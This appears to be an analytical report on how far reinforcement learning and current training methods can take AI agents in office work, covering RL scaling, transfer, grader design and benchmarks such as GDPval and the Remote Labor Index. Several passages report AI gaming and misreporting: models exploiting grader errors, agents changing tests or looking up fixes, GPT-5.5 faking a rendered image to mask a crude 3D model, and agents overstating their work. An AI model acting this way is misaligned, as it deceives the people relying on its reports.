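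I find the reply about costs more persuasive for office work. If an agent spends $2 on reasoning for a simple report and 30 times as much on a harder one, the harder report costs $60, less than most analysts earn in a day. Long reasoning becomes a serious obstacle only if its cost approaches that of the human work, or if more thinking doesn't produce a better report.

Later models don't show the slowdown that Ord's argument might suggest. The best scores on Epoch AI's capability index were still on their faster trend when GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. But Ord's estimate holds the method roughly constant, and labs had been improving their pretraining, data and RL methods, so the scores don't show that RL compute alone was giving good returns.

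### New abilities or existing ones

Researchers also disagree about whether RL teaches a model anything new or only makes it use what it already knows more reliably. They often test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a pretrained model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is then 99.4%. If RL raises its success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) to 60%, pass@256 hardly changes, because the model could already find the answer.

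In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that pretrained models matched or beat their RL-trained versions when both had many attempts at a problem. They concluded that RL mostly strengthens reasoning the model already had, and may even narrow the range of problems it can solve. Another 2025 project, ProRL, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on a mix of reasoning tasks for an unusually long 16,000 GPU-hours. According to Khatri and colleagues' summary, this produced new solution strategies beyond the original model's abilities. Some other researchers found that RL could combine existing skills into new ones, while others found that it did so only on some problems.

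The chess experiments help explain the disagreement, because Shen and colleagues could see the probability of every legal move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves more often than on easy puzzles. This is why the success rate on a single attempt rose steadily while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models.

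RL also led the models to consider more candidate moves and choose better among them, but they didn't look further ahead and still struggled with solutions longer than five moves. If this carries over to language models, it is a bad sign for long projects, though these chess models were tiny.

Whether RL adds new abilities or strengthens existing ones depends partly on how one defines "new", since a move that the model had a 3% chance of making before training was not wholly new to it. The distinction matters less to an employer, who usually wants one correct report and has no easy way to find it among 256 drafts. For long tasks, reliability can amount to a new ability, because errors accumulate. If RL makes a model reliable at every step, the model can finish projects it almost never finished before, even though it could already do each step.

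The sceptics make a stronger case about RL's limits. If RL mostly makes existing abilities reliable, it will run out of things to improve unless pretraining or mid-training adds new abilities. Khatri's finding that a larger model had a much higher ceiling is consistent with this. But making existing abilities reliable and combining them may still achieve a lot, given that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem and that work such as bookkeeping mostly requires skills people have already written about at length.

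### Who makes the practice problems

Extra RL compute is useful only if the model has suitable problems to practise on. A model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt gets the same score, and people in the industry told Epoch AI that they want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Once a model succeeds about 70% of the time, developers may replace the problem with a harder one. Labs therefore use up their problems as their models improve, and the gains from more RL are less automatic than the fall in loss from more pretraining.

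Developers can use software to produce much of this material for programming. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. A program kept those that fixed a described problem and came with tests, and a language model worked out how to install each piece of software. Another program then checked that the tests failed before the fix and passed after it. This left 21,336 usable tasks, just under 5% of the original number. Developers can also create tasks by having a model insert bugs into working code. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

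Accounting has no such public collection, so software engineers have to copy the software and accountants have to write the tasks. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that have started selling such environments, most with fewer than 20 employees. They believe Anthropic uses more than a dozen of these suppliers, and that OpenAI buys from fewer but spends more on data overall and is building its own team.

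Epoch AI spoke or wrote to 18 people at these companies and at labs. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, which would pay for two to 20 hours of work at $100 an hour, though a complex programming task can cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a product like Slack can cost around $300,000, but one copy can support hundreds of tasks. Greenblatt guesses that engineers need a few days to make a good new class of environment and can then produce many variations.

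Finding experts is easier than checking their work. The people Epoch AI interviewed worried most about models that get a high score without doing the task, for example by looking up a later version of the code that contains the fix. Closing such loopholes takes many rounds of testing. Managers also have to make sure that contractors aren't just having a language model write the tasks. One founder said that quality control was the only thing keeping the company from earning more.

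Spending on RL environments is large but still much smaller than spending on compute. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, not counting the cost of the software copies. By comparison, OpenAI expected to spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026.

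Greenblatt thinks labs depend less on this expert work than the spending might suggest. He estimates that if each company could pay people only about $100 million a year to make or label individual pieces of data, AI progress would be less than 25% slower. The cap would not apply to research on better ways of producing data, which he thinks matters more. He also expects AI to take over more of the work, since making training data seems especially easy to speed up with AI.

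He points out that labs don't seem to be hiring huge numbers of mathematicians and security experts to label data, yet their models keep getting better in both fields. But the 25% is his own judgement, and nobody has tested it. Programs can also check many of the results in mathematics and computer security, so training models in these fields may require fewer experts than in accounting or law.

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, Greenblatt also explains why he doesn't expect better environments to produce a sudden jump. Labs were already improving them in 2024 and 2025, which accounts for some of the progress in those years. Each advance can look like a breakthrough to the people working on it, but the trend has always depended on such advances. Any extra effort labs now put into environments will probably come from other work that was almost as useful.

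By the same reasoning, anyone who extends the trend assumes that labs will keep finding improvements of this kind. Greenblatt thinks they probably will, because they are putting in more effort and AI can help. He doubts that AI will suddenly start building good environments by itself, and expects a gradual change in which it first helps people build mediocre ones.

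## Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to other work

A program can check that the departments' figures in a budget report add up to the total, but not that the commentary gives the real reason for an overspend. Much office work is like the commentary. *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, by the investment firm Wing, summarises the "verifier's law" that Jason Wei proposed while at OpenAI: the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Present methods might then produce AI that is excellent at programming but mediocre at analysis, unless skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work or developers find good substitutes for the missing checks.

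### The disagreement

Amodei is almost sure that AI will master work that is hard to check, because he already sees skills from checkable tasks carrying over to it. Patel found it odd that Amodei would emphasize verification so much if he believed this, since people get good at both kinds of work. Patel also doubted that skill at checkable tasks would be enough to automate even software engineering, because engineers write long memos about what to build. Amodei replied that writing such memos is the company's job, not the engineer's, though he accepted that engineers write design documents.

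In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that every capability Anthropic can measure "has so far followed the same curve", including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. Toby Ord, responding that month, expected skills to transfer less to work that can't be checked automatically, and thought progress on such work would level off at a lower point. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

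These claims conflict less than they seem to. Suppose AI's success rate rises from 40% to 90% on checkable tasks and from 10% to 50% on other tasks. Both rates have risen quickly, but the gap between them has grown from 30 percentage points to 40. In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) argues that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it, and estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify. His main disagreement with Ord is about whether progress on those tasks will continue until AI is good enough to employ.

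Anthropic's evidence comes largely from its own engineers' sessions with Claude. By May 2026, Claude was succeeding at 76% of the most open-ended tasks, up from about 26% six months earlier. Claude also graded the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction.

However, an open-ended task can still have an easily checked result. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the debugging setting that caused the crashes, reproduced the problem and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Nobody had told it where to look, but the fix was easy to check by seeing whether the jobs still crashed. The success rate can't keep rising at that pace, because it would pass 100% in three months, so a slowdown alone won't show whether Ord is right about a lower plateau.

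### Transfer to new subjects

Researchers can measure transfer by training a model with RL in one field and testing it in another. Suppose training raises a model's mathematics score from 40 to 80 out of 100, and its budget commentary score from 50 to 54 on a similar scale. The commentary has improved a tenth as much as the mathematics. If that ratio held, even a perfect mathematics score would add only two more points to the commentary. With a ratio of one half, the commentary would already be at 70 and could reach 80. When the ratio is small, more training on the same tasks therefore does little to improve other work.

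In *SPIRAL* (2025), Bo Liu, Leon Guertler and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights by having it play a three-card version of poker against itself, with rewards only for the result of the game. Afterwards it scored 8.6% higher on mathematics tests and 8.4% higher on tests of general reasoning, though it had practised neither. It also did better than a model that learned by imitating 25,000 expert games.

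How well skill transfers depends a lot on the subject. Cheng, Hao and colleagues collected 92,000 checkable problems in six fields for *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). Models got better at mathematics, programming and science after practising in other fields, but made meaningful progress on logic puzzles, simulations and questions about tables only if they practised those directly. The researchers suggest that this is because models see much more of the first three subjects in pretraining. Of the six fields, questions about tables are the closest to spreadsheet work, so training on mathematics may not do much to improve a model's accounting.

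How well skill carries over also depends on the training method. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that most that did well at mathematics did not do correspondingly well elsewhere. They then trained one 14-billion-weight model on mathematics in two ways. The version trained with RL usually kept or improved its other skills, while the version trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some of them. RL may therefore be a better basis for general skill than the weak results of imitation-trained models suggest.

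Some apparent transfer may just be better use of abilities the model already had. Shao, Li and colleagues trained a mathematics model with random rewards (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025), and its score on a standard test still rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training seems to have strengthened habits from pretraining that happened to help, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. The effect largely disappeared in models from other families. A gain after poker practice could have a similar cause, so researchers need to repeat such experiments on several kinds of model.

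The experiments all used small models, and nearly all the tests had right answers. The results are reasonable evidence that gains from RL can transfer from one checkable subject to another. But they don't show how much RL on mathematics improves a leading model's commentary, and Amodei's argument depends on that kind of transfer.

### Transfer to longer tasks

Labs also need skills to carry over from tasks of a few hours to projects that take weeks. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues tested a small version of this in *h1* (2025). They chained school mathematics problems together, using each answer as a number in the next problem, and rewarded a model only for the final answer. They lengthened the chains as the model improved. The model then did better on competition problems that needed more steps than the school problems. In the best case its accuracy roughly doubled, though from a low level.

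A chain of arithmetic problems is easier to continue than a real project because everything the model needs is on the page. A new person could take over halfway through after reading the last answer. Someone taking over a real project would also need to know, for example, why the team rejected an earlier plan and which figures the sales team disputes. A model might learn to take more steps without getting better at keeping track of such context.

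Data from inside AI companies suggest that long, messy work is still much harder than benchmarks imply. OpenAI studied its own agents for *Research acceleration* (2026), and they completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares such internal results with the task lengths that benchmark scores imply. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based length was 33 times the length OpenAI measured internally and 41 times Google's figure. At the OpenAI ratio, a benchmark-based length of 40 hours would correspond to a little over an hour in the internal data.

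Naam also found that the gap widened between June and October 2026 because the length OpenAI measured grew more slowly than the benchmark trend predicted. Part of the gap may come from his method, because he estimated the benchmark-based lengths from models' scores on a general capability index. The companies also chose their own tasks and ways of measuring success. Still, a 33-fold difference is large enough that an employer shouldn't assume an agent can take on projects as long as its benchmark task length.

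Tasks that are easier to check aren't always easier for AI agents to do. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models. Developers can usually test inference code by running it, whereas checking a training run can involve judging whether an unusual measurement matters. The coding may have been harder for reasons unrelated to verification, such as its length or how little similar code is public.

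### Work judged by taste

Transfer to work that people judge by taste is the hardest to measure, since researchers first have to agree on what counts as good. The non-profit Redwood Research collected more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, and compared how experts and models scored them. Todd reports that models have improved rapidly and steadily, and would match experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continued.

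METR tested models on scoring philosophical arguments and on a more creative task, designing new tests of AI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in November. Models did worse than people at scoring the arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff judged none of the models' test designs useful. Designing a useful test may be much harder than scoring someone else's argument, so progress at scoring is limited evidence of progress at creative work.

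Two experiments on AI research show a similar contrast. In one, Anthropic had a group of agents study how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. People chose the problem and a numerical score, and the agents designed every experiment. After 800 combined hours, costing about $18,000, the agents had closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. In the other experiment, Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents write research papers, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers.

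The agents therefore did very well when people gave them a number to improve, but badly when they had to produce something that experts considered worthwhile. This supports the idea of a chasm, though reviewers also reject many papers by people. Kapoor and colleagues call their results a first test, which they plan to repeat with better models and harnesses.

Anthropic also tested models' judgement in smaller decisions. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong approach, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

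With only 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The comparison also favours the models, because Anthropic chose moments when the person's decision could have been better. Favaro and Clark acknowledge this and concede that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. They call it "genuinely unclear" whether present training methods can close those gaps. In their optimistic reading, research taste is another skill that AI lacks for a time and then learns, as it did with explaining jokes.

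Todd gives more examples from ordinary white-collar work. On a benchmark of realistic legal tasks made by Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. People who compare models' creative writing side by side have also rated newer models steadily higher. About 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated, and they bring in about 10% of revenue, so on average they earn less than half as much as other books.

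These figures show that AI is improving at work that people used to consider a matter of judgement, but the improvement may not have come from transfer. Labs may have trained their models on legal tasks with rubrics, and RLHF directly rewards writing that people prefer. Todd's conclusion that progress will continue doesn't require transfer, since he thinks standard methods still work on tasks that are slower or harder to check. But if each field needs its own training, labs have to pay for expert work that broad generalisation would make unnecessary.

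Progress charts also cover only the abilities that researchers have managed to measure. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that AI lacks training signals for mental functions that affect behaviour but are hard to infer from it, such as knowing what one doesn't know, changing approach when circumstances change, and understanding other people. They find that benchmarks largely miss these functions and that no large dataset exists for training them. If they are right, Todd could see rapid progress on every available chart and still miss a weakness that matters at work.

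### Substitutes for an automatic check

When no program can check an answer, developers usually use a preference model, an AI grader or a rubric. A preference model, such as the reward model in RLHF, can score almost anything, but it rewards whatever led people to prefer one answer over another, including length and a confident tone. An AI grader can compare the answer with an expert's or use tools. For example, a grader with access to a company's ledger could look up the invoices behind an accounting explanation.

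A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller ones. If criterion j is worth w_j points, and c_j is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

S = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Suppose a rubric for the budget commentary gives one point each for mentioning every large variance, quoting the right figures, keeping to one page and using plain language, and four points for identifying the real cause of the overspend. A tidy report that blames the wrong supplier but meets the other four criteria scores 4 out of 8, while an untidy one that finds the cause but meets only one other criterion scores 5. If the expert had weighted every criterion equally, the tidy report would have won by four points to two, so the choice of weights affects which kind of report the model learns to write.

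The rubric also has to include the right criteria, and the grader has to be able to judge whether a report meets them. A grader can easily see that a report gives a cause for the overspend, but may need the same invoices, emails and background knowledge as the analyst to know whether it is the real cause.

Gunjal and colleagues tested this kind of training in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). On HealthBench, a collection of medical questions, models trained with rubrics scored up to about 30% higher than models whose grader gave a single overall rating. This shows that dividing a judgement into separate criteria can help a lot. But HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so some of the gain could come from learning to write answers that satisfy lists of criteria.

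### When a model learns the grader's mistakes

Every substitute sometimes gives a good mark to bad work, and training reinforces whatever earns good marks. Suppose one draft in a thousand contains a trick that makes the grader give full marks to a worthless report. If a model writes four drafts and submits the one with the highest score, the choice improves the report, and there is only a 0.4% chance that any of the drafts contains the trick. With 1,000 drafts the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%, so the model will almost certainly submit a worthless report.

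RL can have the same effect by making a successful trick more common. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then trained language models to score well on the smaller ones. The small reward model's score kept rising, while the large one's score, which represented true quality, rose at first and then fell.

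For RL, they found that the true score followed

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

where d measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point. More exactly, d is the square root of the average log ratio between the trained model's probabilities and the original's, the same ratio that the RLHF penalty uses. The constant α sets how much quality improves early on, and β how quickly the grader's mistakes take over.

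If α is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, quality peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7. It falls to 0.98 when d is 5 and returns to its starting level when d is about 7.4. When d is 10, the model is worse than it was before training, even though its score from the grader has kept rising.

Reward models that were larger or trained on more comparisons allowed more improvement before quality fell. The RLHF penalty for drifting from the original model had much the same effect as stopping training early, and did not raise peak quality. These results come from small models writing short answers, and the "true" score also came from a model, so a lab in 2026 can't use them to decide when to stop training an office agent. But they do explain why better scores from a grader are poor evidence that the work is improving, especially late in training.

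Labs can train for longer before the quality of the work peaks by retraining the grader on the tricks it missed, giving it tools to check facts, or having experts review samples of highly rated work. Each remedy takes more human effort, which makes the gains from RL less automatic. Grading errors also affect evaluation, since AI graders have given freelance projects higher marks than people would.

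### Passing the tests and doing the job

Even in programming, where automatic checks work best, code can pass the tests and still be unacceptable. METR asked maintainers of software projects in the SWE-Bench benchmark to review changes written by AI. After adjusting for how often maintainers rejected human changes they had previously accepted, METR estimated that they would reject about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes broke other parts of the software or failed to fix the problem. Others worked but didn't meet the project's code standards.

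If an agent passes the tests on 80% of its tasks and maintainers would accept half of those changes, only 40% of its work is ready to use. Some of the rejected changes probably needed only small repairs. A human programmer would normally get comments from the maintainer and try again, but the agents could not. The agents were also models from 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's staff disagree about the quality of Claude's code, but many think it became as good as the company's human-written code during 2026.

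An agent can also pass a test by cheating, for instance by changing the test or looking up the answer. If an agent did 1,000 tasks a day for a company and cheated on 1% of them, the company would get ten faked results a day. Because a faked result may look just like a good one, someone would have to check all 1,000.

### Computer use and replayable practice

Using a computer through its screen is a good test of whether the difficulty of checking results is the main obstacle to progress. A program can often check whether an agent ordered the right item or submitted the tax return. Yet Patel's June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes much slower progress on computer use than on mathematics and coding. Patel concludes that for progress to be fast, a task also has to be "grindable", meaning a model can practise it many times in parallel from an identical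 starting point.

Programming is easy to practise this way. A lab makes a thousand identical copies of a software project with a missing feature, and an agent works on each. Because the agents all start from the same code, the training algorithm can compare the attempts and reinforce what the successful ones did. A lab can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, since Amazon would detect and block them. Even if it didn't, each purchase could change the stock, the prices or the account's history, so the attempts would no longer be comparable.

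Labs can build copies of websites and office software for AI to practice on, but good copies take a lot of work. Patel expects much faster progress on computer use once AI can write accurate copies by itself, and rebuilding an application is also good programming practice. He sees slow progress on computer use as a warning about skills that AI can't practice in a simulator, such as winning court cases or building a business. The results may take years to arrive, and nobody can retry the same decision a thousand ways.

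Benchmark scores had been rising faster than Patel's description suggests. OSWorld, a benchmark introduced in 2024, has 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as browsers and spreadsheets. At its release, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model about 12%. Anthropic reported 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a revised version in September 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 75.0% for GPT-5.4, slightly above the human figure.

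That rise still fits Patel's explanation, because OSWorld runs on virtual machines that researchers can copy and reset, so a model can practise there at scale. The scores don't measure how well an agent would handle a company's old purchasing system, a website that changes every week or a form it can submit only once. Fortune reported in September 2026 that computer use was still not mainstream. This is consistent with a gap between the benchmark and real offices, though cost and security could also be limiting its use.

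Poor vision may also be part of the problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but got all four attempts in a family of related questions right 85.8% of the time on average. Independent errors would produce about the same result, since 0.97 to the fourth power is 0.885. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, and longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

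An agent that works from images of the screen depends on this weaker skill at every step. Patel also says that models are pretrained on much less high-quality visual material than text, and that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens of context. So slow progress on computer use doesn't prove that a lack of replayable practice is the main obstacle, although that is plausible.

Checking and practice limit different parts of an office job:

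| Task | Can a program check the result soon? | Can a thousand agents start from the same point? |
|---|---|---|
| Reconciling last month's ledger | Yes | Yes |
| Ordering supplies on a live website | Yes | Only on a copy of the site |
| Explaining an overspend | No | Yes |
| Winning back a lost customer | Only after weeks or months | No |

Labs can train agents directly to reconcile ledgers, and should be able to train them to place orders using copies of websites. To train agents to explain why a customer left, labs can give a thousand of them the same records, but they need a grader that can tell the true cause from one that is merely plausible. Another model could play the customer, but the agent would then learn what persuades that model. Patel considers it an open question whether training in enough replayable environments would make an agent good at such work, even if labs spent a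 trillion dollars on those environments instead of billions.

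## How well AI does whole pieces of office work

In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 did 41.3% of a set of real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals clients had paid to do them. The same month, Hong found that neither Fable 5.2 nor any of five other models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Both tests compare whole pieces of work with a human standard, so they are better evidence about office jobs than exam scores are. But they differ in the tasks, how much information the AI gets and who judges the work.

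### Tasks with complete instructions

AI has done especially well on GDPval, a test that OpenAI built and named after gross domestic product. To choose the occupations it covers, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (*GDPval*, 2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American output. In each, they picked the occupations with the highest total pay among those where at least 60% of the work is digital. This gave 44 occupations, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year.

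Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on work they had done. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. On average, each of the 1,320 tasks would take an expert about seven hours, and a few would take weeks.

Patwardhan and colleagues scored the models on 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. For each task, experts in the same occupation looked at the request and ranked unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a professional. Each comparison took more than an hour. Every model did each task three times and three experts judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of its comparisons.

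Ties count in the model's favour, so Claude's distance from parity isn't exactly 2.4 percentage points. A model that was as good as a professional and tied with them 10% of the time would score 55%. The score also doesn't measure how much of the work an employer could use, because a report that loses to a better one may still be good enough, and one that wins may contain a serious mistake.

The experts' judgements were also noisy, with two experts agreeing 71% of the time. Experts could sometimes guess which work came from AI, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

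Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't follow the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently wrote that they would provide a file and then didn't. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, some of which were easy to fix. For example, more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt to get GPT-5 to check its work and look at each page as an image. The squares disappeared, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points.

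Appearance may also have helped the models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that Claude's win rate was 45% on spreadsheets and 48% on presentations, much higher than on plain text. The article says the reviewers probably responded to neat layouts even when the content was no better. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the plain-text tasks came from different occupations, which could also explain some of the gap.

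OpenAI has since reported much higher scores against professionals: 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. But OpenAI has published the requests and reference files for the 220 tasks, so developers can train their models on similar ones. Mercor, which sells training data, wrote new tasks of the same kind and tested models on both sets:

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's tasks |
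|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

All five models did worse on Mercor's new tasks than on the public ones, perhaps because the new tasks are harder. Difficulty alone doesn't easily explain why Fable 5 came last on the public tasks and first on the new ones. Some of the other models may have been trained more on tasks like the public ones. Mercor's scores may not be win rates against professionals, so they are more useful for comparing the two sets of tasks than for measuring progress since 2025.

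The testing company Artificial Analysis also uses GDPval's tasks, but it rates models against one another, so its ratings don't show how often a model would do better than a professional such as an accountant. Claude Opus 5.5 leads its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with 1866 points, on a scale that fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. If the points work like chess ratings, Opus 5.5 would do better than the DeepSeek model about 82% of the time.

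GDPval's main weakness as a measure of office work is that somebody has already worked out what needs doing. Patwardhan and colleagues give the model all the context in one request, and it completes the task without asking anyone anything. They leave out tasks that depend on talking to colleagues, using a company's own software or knowing a lot that nobody has written down. The models did worse when they were given less context. If the October budget report were a GDPval task, the request would include all eleven emails, and the model wouldn't have to notice that a twelfth department hadn't replied.

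### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses work that clients had already bought. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 Upwork freelancers contributed to the collection, and the researchers narrowed 550 projects down to 240. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

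In one project, the AI receives a recorded voiceover and must make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. In another, it receives a photograph and measurements of an engagement ring and must model the same ring with a different stone. Three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as meeting the brief at least as well. Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time.

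In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects (2.5%). Of the failed projects, 45.6% were of poor quality and 35.7% were incomplete, for example with missing files or videos that ended too soon. Others had corrupt files or were inconsistent, such as a house that changed shape between drawings. The few successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

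In July 2026, *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had raised the best score to 16.1%. That figure was provisional because American export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects (新智元, *AI打工大排行*, 2026). The score is now 15.8% (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). These figures correspond to 35 successes out of 218 and 38 out of 240, so finishing the test made little difference. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

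By November, the leading model, Fable 5.2, had reached 41.3%, or about 99 projects if Anthropic used all 240. Two others released that autumn, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each scored about half that, at roughly 21% in Anthropic's table.

Better models account for only part of the progress since 2025, because the evaluators also changed the set-up. At launch, they let agents spend at most $30 per project. In July, they raised the limit to $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. They also gave agents up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip when needed, and a computer with more than 30 professional programs.

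The Center for AI Safety also changed the harness. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, both coding tools, and were given the ability to operate programs through the screen. A second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it judged the work acceptable or the budget ran out. The Center added this step because agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work.

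There are no published scores for the 2025 models in the new set-up, so we can't say how much of the improvement came from the set-up. But it can't explain the difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, because both used the same harness, although Fable 5 had a larger budget. A company using AI would choose the best harness it could get, so the later scores are more relevant to employers. Those scores support the looser version of the claim about present methods more than the strict one.

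A client pays for failed projects as well as successful ones. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 limit on every project, each success would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer's fee of $633. With the same spending and a 41.3% success rate, each success would cost about $360. The true costs would be lower, since most projects finished before they reached the limit. But the client would also have to check all the work and pay someone else to redo the failed projects.

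The RLI's projects are an odd sample of knowledge work, with a lot of design, architecture, video and 3D modelling, and nothing that requires conversation with the client, such as tutoring or customer service. An AI that fails at animation could still be a competent bookkeeper, and one that animates well could still be bad at finding out what a client wants. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, a benchmark review, gives the verdict "Not enough info", which neither endorses the RLI nor finds it flawed.

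### When AI grades the work

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it. Its AI grader opened each project in the appropriate programs and decided whether a client would accept the work. Researchers adjusted how strict the grader was until its results matched the human success rate of 3.3% for four earlier models. Then they used it on two newer ones:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI grader |
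|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The grader ranked the models in roughly the right order but overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8's by a factor of 2.3. Even if it passed every project that human evaluators accepted, they would have rejected more than half of the work it passed.

One reason is that grading work well requires the same skills as doing it. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and provide a 3D model with realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was crude and misshapen, so it used an image generator to fake an attractive picture. A grader could discover this only by opening and examining the 3D file, and today's agents are still weak at operating 3D software.

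The newer models may also have produced more work that was almost good enough. If the grader can easily reject an empty file but not a polished drawing with the wrong dimensions, it will make more mistakes as the work improves. The researchers couldn't have found this problem by testing the grader only on work from weak models.

Labs that use AI graders in training face the same risk. OpenAI had a similar but smaller problem with GDPval. Its automatic grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than experts agreed with one another, and OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for experts. However, the grader compares two pieces of work, and a grader can rank work quite well but still misjudge whether any of it is acceptable.

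### Banking, law and tax

Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark, released in January 2026, is closer to work in a large firm. It has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. An agent works inside a simulated company with its own files and tools, and passes a task only if it meets every criterion in an expert's rubric. A rubric for a legal memo might require the memo to stay within 1,500 words, identify a musician as an independent contractor and reach the right conclusion about who owns the recordings.

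When the benchmark launched, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of the tasks on its first attempt. That score is a starting point and doesn't show what models could do by the end of 2026. The benchmark's main weakness is that it checks work only against written criteria, so a memo could meet them all and still give a client bad advice about something the criteria don't cover.

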